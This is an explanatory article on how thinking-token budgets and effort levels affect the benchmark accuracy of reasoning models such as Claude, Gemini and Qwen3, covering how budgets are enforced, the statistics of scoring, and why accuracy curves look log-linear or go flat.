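# Benchmark accuracy and thinking-token budgets in hybrid reasoning models

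## What a thinking budget controls and how its effect is measured

A thinking budget limits how many tokens a language model may write while it works through a question, before it gives its answer. Tokens are the word pieces that a model produces. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. Many models since late 2024 reason in text before they answer. They try an approach, check it, and sometimes drop it for another, and the tokens they use for this are called thinking tokens. Users pay for these tokens and wait for them, so it matters how much they improve accuracy. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each published charts of a model's test score against its thinking budget. People usually describe those charts as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. OpenAI had published a similar-looking chart for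 its model o1 in September 2024.

The 2025 charts mostly concern hybrid reasoning models, which can either answer at once or reason in text first, as the user chooses. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, stressed that turning thinking on gives the same model more room to reason and does not switch the user to a different one. A budget curve therefore holds the model constant and varies only the amount of reasoning. Some models with a budget are not hybrids. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, users can set the budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro always thinks and takes no budget below 128 tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* lists the original Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, as a hybrid and a later version of it as thinking-only.

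A model's thinking budget can differ from the number of tokens it uses. A model with a budget of 32,000 tokens may finish an easy question in 900. Anthropic noted under its chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model generally stops before using its full budget. Plotting accuracy against the budget can therefore produce quite a different chart from plotting it against tokens used, even for the same model and questions.

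### How developers enforce a budget

The crudest way to limit thinking is to cap everything the model writes. Google offers such a cap and warns developers that if the model reaches it while still reasoning, the output will be truncated or empty. Such an output counts as a wrong answer on a benchmark. A thinking budget must instead end the reasoning and still get an answer from the model.

Alibaba has explained its method in the most detail, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* by Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025). Suppose a user sets a thinking budget of 4,000 tokens for a question on which the model would otherwise use 10,000.

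1. The model starts writing inside a thinking block, a stretch of text that special markers separate from the answer.
2. The software that runs the model counts the tokens. If the model had closed the block by itself after 3,000, it would have gone on to its answer and the budget would have made no difference.
3. At 4,000 tokens the software halts the model, wherever in the argument it happens to be, and inserts a fixed sentence. The sentence is in the first person. It begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and goes on to announce a solution based on the thinking so far. A marker that closes the thinking block follows.
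4. The model resumes. A language model continues whatever text it has, and this text now consists of the question, 4,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning and an announcement that the solution comes next. So it writes a solution.

Truncation means stopping the model's reasoning before it has finished. How often this happens at each budget strongly affects the shape of the accuracy-budget curve.

Alibaba did not explicitly train Qwen3 to do the last step. After the initial training on web-scale text, Alibaba trained the model in four more stages. The first two taught it long chains of reasoning, through worked examples and then through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on problems such as mathematics and code. The third stage, which the team calls Thinking Mode Fusion, trained it on a mixture of two kinds of example. In one, a full chain of reasoning comes before the answer.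 The model from the second stage generated these chains, and the team filtered them. In the other, an empty thinking block comes before the answer. A flag in the user's message, /think or /no_think, sets which kind of response the model produces. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on general tasks.

After fusion, the model had practice at answering after complete reasoning and after none. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the ability to answer from incomplete reasoning "emerges naturally" from this combination. The claim is plausible but thinly supported. The team compared Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, before and after fusion, but only with full thinking and with no thinking, not at budgets in between. It is therefore unclear how well the earlier, thinking-only model would have handled the same inserted sentence. With thinking on, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition,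 fell from 83.8 to 81.9 after fusion. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened its skill at hard problems, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

Anthropic discloses less about its mechanism, and its description has changed. In October 2025 it described the budget as the maximum number of tokens Claude may use for reasoning, and said Claude might not use all of it, especially above 32,000. By September 2026 its current documentation page, *Extended thinking*, called the budget a target rather than a strict cap, with a separate hard limit on total output. The same page mentions, in a passage about caching, that the value of the budget goes into the prompt. Qwen3's method, by contrast, lets the model run and cuts it off, so the first 4,000 tokens come from the same process whether the budget is 4,000 or 32,000. A Claude model that can read the number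 in its prompt could plan a shorter argument from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it does, or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet already received the number this way.

Google's control for Gemini 2.5 is looser still. Google writes that the budget "guides" the model and that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget, depending on the prompt. The maximum budget is 24,576 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32,768 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a setting of −1 lets the model decide how much to think. A point at 8,000 tokens on a Gemini chart may therefore include some questions on which the model used more than 8,000 thinking tokens, which should not happen on a Qwen3 chart.

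### How to make a budget curve

The charts use a few standard tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote them to be hard for people outside the field, even with web access. LiveCodeBench is a set of dated programming contest problems, so testers can choose ones too recent to be in the model's training data.

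To make a curve, the tester fixes the model, the questions, the prompt and the sampling settings, and then runs the whole test at one budget after another. A model's output involves chance, and the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers therefore repeat each question and average. For its main results the Qwen team ran every AIME question 64 times and every GPQA Diamond question 10 times. With $N$ questions, $k$ attempts at each and $c_i$ correct attempts on question $i$, the score is

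$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k}$$

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt, estimated by averaging over many attempts. A question that the model solves in 48 of 64 attempts counts as 0.75. Pass@1 is easily confused with pass@64, which gives full credit if any of the 64 attempts succeeds and can be much higher. An intermediate version of the small model Qwen3-8B scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 90.0 by pass@64.

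Even a run with no thinking budget has a limit on its total output. In its main tests, the Qwen team set this limit at 32,768 tokens, and raised it to 38,912 on AIME to leave more space for thinking. If an accuracy curve flattens close to such a limit, the limit may have caused the last part of the flattening.

The last step is to plot accuracy against the budget, with the budget on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. A straight line means that both steps add the same number of points. Here is an invented model that starts at 40% and gains 5 points with each doubling:

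| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling | Extra tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – | – |
| 2,000 | 45% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 5 points | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 55% | 5 points | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | 60% | 5 points | 8,000 |
| 32,000 | 65% | 5 points | 16,000 |

As a formula, with $B$ for the budget, the accuracy in percent is

$$A(B) = 40 + 5\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{1000}\right)$$

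The line rises steadily, but the first 5 points took 1,000 extra tokens and the last 5 took 16,000, or sixteen times as many per point. On a linear axis, the same numbers make a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The line also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. It would reach that limit after seven more doublings, at about 4.1 million tokens per question, and a real curve has to bend before then.

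A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero, so the score with thinking switched off, often the most interesting comparison, must appear to one side of the chart or be left out.

### How much thirty questions can tell

One year's AIME has 30 questions across two exams, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points on a single run. The 5-point gain in the table above is one and a half questions. Differences of that size between neighbouring points on a one-run curve mean very little.

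Averaging repeated runs reduces only part of the chance error in a benchmark score. Suppose a model scores 70% on a 30-question test. If it has a 70% chance of solving each question, the standard error of one run, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 30}$, or 8.4 points. Averaging 64 runs divides this by eight, to about 1 point. If the model instead always solves 21 of the questions and never solves the other 9, every run gives exactly 70%. But another test of the same difficulty might easily have contained 18 questions that the model can solve, or 24. The standard error from the choice of questions is again 8.4 points, and repeating the runs does not reduce it. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 3.3 points, which is better but still not small.

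Every point on a budget curve uses the same questions, so an exam that happens to suit the model tends to raise all the scores together, and the differences between budgets vary less from exam to exam than the scores themselves. The slope still depends on the exam. If three of the 30 questions happen to need about 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the curve will rise by up to 10 percentage points around that budget, and next year's curve may rise at a different one.

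### From token budgets to effort levels

Researchers cannot redraw the 2025 curve in the same way for a current Claude model. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* states that Claude models numbered 4.7 and later return an error when a request sets a numerical budget. The 4.6 models still accept one, although Anthropic has deprecated it, and for the 4.5 generation and earlier it remains the only way to turn thinking on. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception and accepts both a numerical budget and the newer control. AWS, a cloud provider that hosts Claude, describes the same rejections in its *Adaptive thinking* documentation.

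The budget's replacement is an effort level, which guides how much the model thinks without fixing a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Unlike the budget, effort also applies to the visible answer and to tool use. Users cannot turn thinking off on Fable 5.2, but at low effort a Claude model may still skip it on a simple question. Whether the model thinks, which the user of a hybrid model chose in 2025, now depends partly on the model.

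Google made a similar change in November 2025, when its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* introduced thinking levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees. Gemini 3 models still accepted a numerical budget so that older software would keep working, but Google warned that using one with Gemini 3 Pro could lead to unexpected performance. By September 2026, Google's guide listed thinking levels for every model it covered, from the 2.5 models, which had originally used budgets, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

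Alibaba has kept the numerical budget longest. As of April 2026, Qwen's *Thinking* documented a cap on thinking tokens for every thinking-capable model from Qwen3 onward. When a model reaches the cap, it stops thinking and answers immediately, much as in the 2025 report. One interface to the models does not accept the cap, so Alibaba Cloud provides an effort setting there. For the newer Qwen3.8, Qwen names an effort setting as the way to tune reasoning depth.

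Effort levels make curves harder to draw because the spacing between levels is undefined. "High" does not necessarily mean twice as many tokens as "medium", so a straight line on a chart of accuracy against effort level has no particular meaning. Testers can instead record the tokens used, which both Anthropic and Google report with each response, and plot accuracy against the average at each level. They have to repeat this for each model, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as Anthropic notes of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

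## Reading the Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 curves

Anthropic, Google and Alibaba published their budget charts between February and July 2025, when all three still offered numerical budgets. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the charts, so the scores are out of date, but the log-linear summary is based on these curves.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2024

Anthropic's chart covers one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on one test, AIME 2024. In the accompanying text, Anthropic writes that accuracy on maths questions "improves logarithmically" with the number of thinking tokens the model may use. Anthropic does not give an equation, the exact accuracy at any point, or the number of attempts per question.

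It is also unclear whether the horizontal axis shows the thinking tokens Claude is allowed per problem or the tokens it used. The caption refers to tokens allowed, but it also says the plot includes the tokens Claude used to summarise its final answer, which makes most sense if the axis counts tokens Claude wrote. Anthropic's text description of the image also refers to tokens used. The chart therefore probably shows tokens used, while the sentence about logarithmic improvement concerns tokens allowed.

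Accuracy can have quite different slopes when plotted against the token budget and against tokens used, and a curve that is straight on one plot may well bend on the other. In an invented example, doubling the budget from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raises average use from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and accuracy by 2 points. Tokens used grow by only a third, which is 0.415 of a doubling, so the gain is 2 points per doubling of the budget but 4.8 points per doubling of tokens used.

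Anthropic's claim, which uses mathematics as its example, does not hold on every kind of task. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on HumorBench, which asks models to explain the jokes in cartoon captions. Raising the model's budget above the minimum of 1,024 tokens lowered its score. Most of its responses ran to only a few hundred tokens, and the researchers found the decline puzzling. A cap that a model never reaches should not affect its score. It could do so if the prompt included the size of the budget, as Anthropic's later documentation describes, but chance or the few captions that took the most thought might also explain the drop.

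### Gemini 2.5 on three tests

Google published two budget charts. The first appeared in April 2025 in Doshi's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025), which introduced the model. According to the chart's caption, reasoning quality improves as the budget increases, but the text gives no scores. The second is in Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It dates from July 2025, since the report's 17 June version does not include it.

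The July chart has one panel each for AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, whose problems date from October 2024 to January 2025. The budget doubles five times, from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens. According to Google's methodology section, Gemini scores are pass@1 with default sampling settings, averaged over several trials on the smaller tests. Google writes in *Gemini 2.5* that a larger budget lets the model "scale its performance and achieve significantly higher accuracy", but gives no figures for the gains in the text.

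The range of labels on a vertical axis gives an upper limit on the gain a curve can show, although the labels themselves are not scores. The limits below are approximate because an axis can extend a little past its last label.

| Test | Axis labels | Largest gain that fits | Most per doubling, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 65% to 90% | about 25 points | about 5 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 45% to 80% | about 35 points | about 7 points |
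| GPQA Diamond | 78% to 88% | about 10 points | about 2 points |

On GPQA Diamond, 2 points is four questions out of 198.

The caption of the Gemini chart doesn't name the model, even in the December 2025 revision of *Gemini 2.5*, but it is almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. The budgets go up to 32,768 tokens, which is the maximum for Pro and more than Flash accepts. Google also reports AIME 2025 scores of 88.0% for Pro and 72.0% for Flash, and the chart's axis reaches 90%, which suits Pro's score. If the model is Pro, the chart doesn't show a hybrid reasoning model, since users can't turn Pro's thinking off.

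Google DeepMind lists scores for Flash, a hybrid model, with thinking off and on. Thinking raised the score from 61.6% to 72.0% on AIME 2025, from 41.1% to 55.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 78.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond.

The same table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.0% on LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025, whereas the July report gives it 74.2% on problems from the same months. This 5.2-point gap between two official scores for one model is not much less than the upper limit on the average gain per doubling in the LiveCodeBench panel, so readers should be cautious about small differences.

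### Google's chart across model launches

Another Google chart plots performance in mathematics, code and science against test-time compute (the computation spent answering a question) on a logarithmic scale. Its points are successive Gemini models, from 2.0 Flash Experimental, which did not think, to the first released version of 2.5 Pro, so it is not a budget curve, though it is easy to mistake for one. Jack Rae, the technical lead for thinking in Gemini, showed the chart in a 2025 talk, which AI Engineer's *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* transcribes. He took the trend as a sign that "test-time scaling is working empirically".

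Much more than thinking changed between those models. Rae said in the same talk that Google was also improving pre-training and post-training, and AI Engineer notes that the chart does not isolate the effect of compute. Google's published scores on AIME 2025 give a rough idea of how much this matters:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash, without thinking: 29.7%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off: 61.6%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on: 72.0%
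- Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on: 88.0%

The score rises by 58.3 points from the first result on the launch chart to the last. Turning thinking on within a single model accounts for 10.4 of those points. The largest step, 31.9 points, is between two models that both had thinking off. Some of that gain may still come from test-time compute, because a model with thinking off can work through a problem in its visible answer. Even so, the chart doesn't show what a larger budget would do for any one of these models.

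### Qwen3-235B-A22B on four tests

Alibaba's May 2025 chart shows Qwen3-235B-A22B's results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team calls the improvements from a larger thinking budget "scalable and smooth". Qwen's launch post had called them "directly correlated" with the budget. The team also expects further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. It introduces this claim with "we observe" but leaves the experiment for future work.

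Unlike Google, Alibaba published scores for the charted model with thinking off as well as with full thinking:

| Test | Thinking off | Full thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7% | 81.5% | 56.8 points |
| AIME 2024 | 40.1% | 85.7% | 45.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 70.7% | 35.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.9% | 71.1% | 8.2 points |

These scores come from Alibaba's main results, where the two modes also used slightly different sampling settings and, on LiveCodeBench, different prompts. For the thinking runs, the team removed the official prompt's instruction to return only the program, so that the model could think more freely. With thinking off, the model had no thinking block and was also instructed to leave reasoning out of its answer. That instruction may account for some of the 35.4 points.

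Alibaba drew its curves for mathematics, science and coding, where thinking helps most, and curves for some other tests would look very different. Full thinking raised the same model's score by only 0.2 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and lowered it by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. On an in-house test of writing to a requested length, thinking lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's score from 87.3 to 73.5.

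Gains also vary with model size. On AIME 2025, thinking added 12.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest in the family, and 46.5 points for Qwen3-4B. The slope measured on one model does not reliably predict the slope for another, even within the same family.

Later Qwen models can't be compared in quite the same way because Qwen released the two modes as separate models, Qwen3-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-Thinking-2507. The difference between their scores reflects different training as well as different amounts of thinking.

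### Working out points per doubling

The slope of a budget curve is the gain in accuracy divided by the number of doublings. If accuracy rises from $A_1$ to $A_2$ as the budget rises from $B_1$ to $B_2$, then

$$s = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{\log_2(B_2/B_1)}$$

Qwen3-235B-A22B gained 56.8 points on AIME 2025, but the lower score is for no thinking, and a budget of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Calculating a slope therefore requires assuming a starting budget. If the model scored 24.7% at 1,024 tokens and 81.5% at 32,768, the slope would be 56.8 / 5, or 11.4 points per doubling. Starting at 2,048 tokens would make it 14.2. Assuming five doublings on GPQA Diamond as well gives 1.6 points per doubling. I would put more weight on the ratio of the AIME slope to the GPQA slope, roughly seven to one, than on either slope.

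The assumption about the starting score can also fail. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores at every doubling for Skywork-R1V3, a model that reasons about images as well as text, on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images:

| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% | – |
| 2,000 | 67.7% | 6.1 points |
| 4,000 | 72.3% | 4.6 points |
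| 8,000 | 75.2% | 2.9 points |
| 16,000 | 76.0% | 0.8 points |

Without thinking, the model scored 68.9%, higher than with a budget of 1,024 or 2,000 tokens. If Qwen3 behaves the same way, its curve starts below its score with thinking off, and the true slope is steeper than the estimate.

A curve can be steep because the model starts from a low score, so a steep slope does not mean a better model. On AIME 2025, the Gemini curve rises by at most about 5 points per doubling of the thinking budget, less than half the estimate for Qwen3. The Gemini model had less room to improve because it already scored well at the smallest budget. Its accuracy axis starts at 65%, while Qwen3 scored 24.7% with thinking off.

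### Who called the curves logarithmic?

Only Anthropic described its accuracy gains as logarithmic. Google reported significantly higher accuracy and Alibaba reported smooth improvement, and both descriptions fit any curve that keeps rising. None of the three developers gave a fitted equation in the text. Google's budget labels double at each step, which makes the axis logarithmic but does not imply that accuracy rises logarithmically with the budget.

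A straight line can fit the scores well even when the gains are shrinking. The Skywork team describes its result as a "test-time scaling law", and a straight line through its five data points, with the budget on a logarithmic axis, has a slope of 3.6 percentage points per doubling and accounts for 92% of the variation in the scores. But the gain per doubling falls at every step, from 6.1 points to 0.8. Because the curve is flattening, the line lies above the scores at both ends and below them in the middle. Extending the line to 32,000 tokens gives a score of 81.5%, whereas the last measured doubling suggests a score not far above 76%. The gains from each doubling are a better test of a log-linear relationship than the overall fit, but readers can check them only if the developer publishes the data points.

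The vertical scale can also mislead. In Google's chart, the GPQA Diamond axis spans about 10 points and the AIME axis about 25, so in panels of equal height, a 5-point gain on GPQA Diamond looks as large as a 12.5-point gain on AIME. Fitting each axis to its own data would likewise make Qwen3's 8.2-point gain on GPQA Diamond look as large as its 56.8-point gain on AIME 2025. On a common scale from 0 to 100%, the AIME curve would rise more than half the height of the chart, and the GPQA Diamond curve about a twelfth.

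## Why gains follow the logarithm of the budget and where they stop

Some software, such as Alibaba's for Qwen3, enforces a thinking budget by cutting off the model's thinking at the limit. A larger budget can then change an answer only if the smaller budget interrupted the model on that question. The shape of the accuracy curve therefore depends on the natural chain length, which is the number of thinking tokens the model would write on each question without a limit.

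Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, expressed this as a formula. They ran Qwen3-8B and two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking on and off under a series of token limits. Their main tests were GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, which consists of 500 competition problems. Let $F(b)$ be the share of chains that finish within a budget of $b$ tokens, $\alpha_c$ the model's accuracy when its chain finishes, and $\alpha_t$ its accuracy when the budget truncates the chain. Then

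$$A(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \bigl(1 - F(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t$$

At 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its GSM8K chains and got 99.0% of those questions right. It got 31.8% right on the other 62.6%. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%, the score Nie and colleagues observed. The formula is just a weighted average of the two groups of questions, so it has to match the score, and the match is not evidence for a theory of reasoning. The formula is useful because it splits a score into parts that a tester can measure separately.

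Nie and colleagues applied one token cap to the reasoning and the answer together, so truncated outputs often had no answer, and they used the last number in the output instead. Qwen3's own procedure leaves room for an answer, which should make $\alpha_t$ higher. Nie and colleagues tested a similar procedure on 106 hard MATH-500 problems for which the output had been truncated at 1,024 tokens. The model got 10.4% right under the shared cap, and 35.8% when it read its unfinished reasoning in a separate pass and answered with thinking off.

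### A worked example

Suppose a model's natural chain lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. That range contains five doublings, so 20% of the chains finish within each one. Suppose also that the model gets 90% of questions right when it finishes and 30% when it doesn't. Each doubling of the budget within that range then raises accuracy on a fifth of the questions from 30% to 90%, which adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 points to the overall score.

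| Budget (tokens) | Chains finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 42% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 60% | 66% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 78% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 90% |

The curve is exactly log-linear up to 32,000 tokens and then flat, because no chains are left to truncate. With the two accuracies held constant, the gain from one doubling is

$$A(2b) - A(b) = (\alpha_c - \alpha_t)\,\bigl(F(2b) - F(b)\bigr)$$

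A log-linear curve can therefore arise even when each problem has a single length at which the model finishes it, rather than improving gradually with more thinking. The line in the example is straight because those lengths are spread over many doublings.

Benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions tend to produce such a spread. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen3-8B scored 11.6%, 44.2% and 81.4% at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. On the hardest level, it scored 2.2%, 6.7% and 21.6%. Accuracy on the easy questions had made most of its gains before accuracy on the hard ones had risen much, so the average rises over a wider range of budgets than either group alone.

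### What the example leaves out

The two accuracies don't stay constant in practice. Easy questions finish first, so the questions that finish later are harder and $\alpha_c$ tends to fall as the budget grows. Truncated chains also get further before the cut, which can raise $\alpha_t$. Both accuracies shifted for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500:

| Budget (tokens) | Chains finished | Accuracy when finished | Accuracy when truncated | Overall |
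|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 100% | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| 2,048 | 17.8% | 78.7% | 36.5% | 44.0% |

The 100% is based on one question. Still, using the first row's accuracies to predict the score at 2,048 tokens would have given 32%, about 12 points too low. Nearly half of the 26-point gain came from truncated chains, which contributed 17.8 points to the first score and 30.0 to the second. Predictions are more accurate where the accuracies are more stable. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues used random samples of 50 questions to predict scores across a range of budgets, with a typical error of 3.5 points.

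Truncated chains can score well because a model often reaches its answer long before it stops reasoning. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, interrupted Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 thinking tokens and made it answer immediately. On 1,276 hard problems in mathematics and other graduate-level subjects, 54% of the thinking tokens came after the answer had stopped changing. Accuracy under a procedure like Qwen3's therefore depends more on where the answer settles than on where the chain ends. This need not change the slope, because if every answer settled halfway through its chain, the curve on a logarithmic axis would keep its shape and move one doubling to the left.

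Natural chain lengths are also unlikely to be spread perfectly evenly. If they cluster around a typical length, the curve is S-shaped. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, found this shape when they capped the output of single models, as part of a study of how many models should debate a question within a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero until the cap reached the length a solution needs, rose sharply and then levelled off. Among the formulas they compared, the best fit overall was

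$$A(b) = p_{\max}\,\frac{b^{\kappa}}{b^{\kappa} + b_0^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the accuracy with an unlimited budget, $b_0$ is the budget at which accuracy reaches half of $p_{\max}$, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reading the fraction as the probability that a solution fits within the budget, which makes it a smooth version of $F(b)$.

The middle of this S-curve is nearly straight. With $p_{\max}$ = 100% and $\kappa$ = 1, for example, the four doublings from $b_0/4$ to $4b_0$ add 13.3, 16.7, 16.7 and 13.3 points. A chart covering only those budgets would look log-linear, especially with some noise in the scores. The next two doublings would add 8.9 and 5.2 points.

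### A logarithmic fit on medical questions

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, fitted an explicit logarithm to results from hybrid models, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. They tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models of many sizes on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice medical questions. The budgets were zero, five values from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and unlimited. For Qwen3 they used the built-in budget control, and for DeepSeek-R1 they cut finished chains to length. With accuracy as a fraction, $B$ for the budget and $M$ for the model's size in billions of parameters, their fit was

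$$A = \alpha \ln(B + 1) + \beta \ln M + \gamma, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.08$$

Adding 1 to the budget lets the formula include a budget of zero.

The fitted slope of 0.08 doesn't match the reported gains. It implies about 5.5 points per doubling at larger budgets and 55 points (0.08 × ln(1,025)) from no thinking to 1,024 tokens, but Bi and colleagues report that thinking improved accuracy by 15 to 20% in smaller models and 5 to 10% in larger ones. They found that most models improved quickly up to 256 tokens and much less beyond 512. The study is good evidence of diminishing returns on questions very different from competition mathematics, but its coefficient is not a usable estimate of points per doubling.

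### Response lengths and flattening

Skywork-R1V3's gains on MMMU had almost vanished by 16,000 tokens. The last doubling added 0.8 points, or about seven of the test's 900 questions.

Response lengths explain much of this. The budget in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* limits everything the model writes, including its answer, and the average response was only 1,272 tokens. At most 16% of responses can be longer than 8,000 tokens, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1,272. Doubling the budget from 8,000 tokens could therefore help on fewer than one question in six.

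The same limit explains why Skywork-R1V3 did worse at its two smallest budgets than with thinking off. It used an average of only 263 tokens without thinking, but its responses were longer with thinking on, and a small budget cut many of them off. Thinking improves the score only when enough chains finish. If the model in the worked example scored 60% with thinking off, half of its chains would have to finish for thinking to match that score, which takes a budget of about 5,700 tokens.

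A low score at a small budget may show only that a model's reasoning is too long for the budget. On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.1% and 93.2% with thinking off, but 56.9% and 15.5% with thinking on. The median reasoning chain was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Why a curve goes flat

Testers can't tell from the score alone why a curve has flattened. They also need to know how many tokens the model used, how many chains the budget still truncated, and how accurate the finished chains were.

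Models often stop reasoning well before they reach their budget. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on up to ten sets of multiple-choice questions, with one attempt per question. It raised the reasoning budget from 1,024 tokens ("low") to 8,192 ("medium"), with a separate allowance of 4,096 tokens for the answer. These three doublings added between 0.48 points for GPT-5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. At medium, the models used on average only 7% to 20% of the budget. Turning reasoning on mattered much more for GPT-5.4, which gained 12.74 points between no reasoning and medium. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 and scored no better at low than with reasoning off.

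*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports a similar plateau for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a text-search task. Once thinking was enabled, larger budgets made no noticeable difference, probably because the model typically thought for 1,000 tokens or fewer. A chart of accuracy against budget would make such a model look unable to benefit from more thinking, even though it barely thought longer at larger budgets.

A curve also flattens when the questions are too easy. Qwen3.5-9B got all 335 of Lorup's code problems right, and none of its chains reached the 32,000-token budget, so a larger budget could not have improved its score.

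In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its makers trained it on the larger model's output. On 200 questions from each benchmark, accuracy was essentially flat from 256 thinking tokens upward, at about 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500. Many questions were therefore still too hard for the model under these conditions, which suggests that accuracy did not level off because the benchmarks were too easy.

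One possible explanation is that the model kept working on the problem in its answer. Oladri and colleagues limited only the thinking block, and the whole output could run to 10,000 tokens. Nie and colleagues capped the whole output of a similar model, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, and its MATH-500 score rose from 28.4% at 1,024 tokens to 49.0% at 4,096. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and settings differ, but it suggests that a flat curve may result from limiting only the thinking block. The MATH-500 plateau is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the budget at which the model reached nearly its full accuracy ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested.

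Finally, the remaining questions may be too hard for the model. On the hard set, 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's chains hit the 32,000-token budget. When Lorup let them continue up to 80,000 tokens, the model solved a net 32 more of the 1,276 problems, a gain of 2.5 points for 1.3 doublings of the budget. It still failed about 310 problems, and at most 21 of those chains were still running at 80,000 tokens. In more than nine in ten of the remaining failures, the model had therefore stopped by itself with a wrong answer. A higher limit would not have changed those attempts, although a new attempt might have succeeded.

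Some chains don't finish within any practical budget. On 200 older AIME problems, Oladri and colleagues' model finished 56.5% of its chains, typically after about 4,100 tokens, and got 96.5% of those right. The other 43.5% were still running at 10,000 tokens, and the model got only 11.5% of those right. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the unfinished chains, because the order of the problems in the exam, a rough guide to difficulty, explained less than a fifth of the variation in which chains finished. The researchers also always chose the model's most likely next token. DeepSeek advises against this because it can cause endless repetition, so some of the plateau may come from the sampling setting.

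### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Raising a limit lets a model continue if it hasn't finished. Some experiments instead force it to continue after it would have stopped, so their results shouldn't be read as budget curves like those Alibaba published.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at fixed thinking budgets. They appended "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish early and ended its reasoning only at the chosen budget. They raised the budget in steps of 500 tokens up to 16,000. On 60 AIME problems, R1's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens, then fell to 53.1%.

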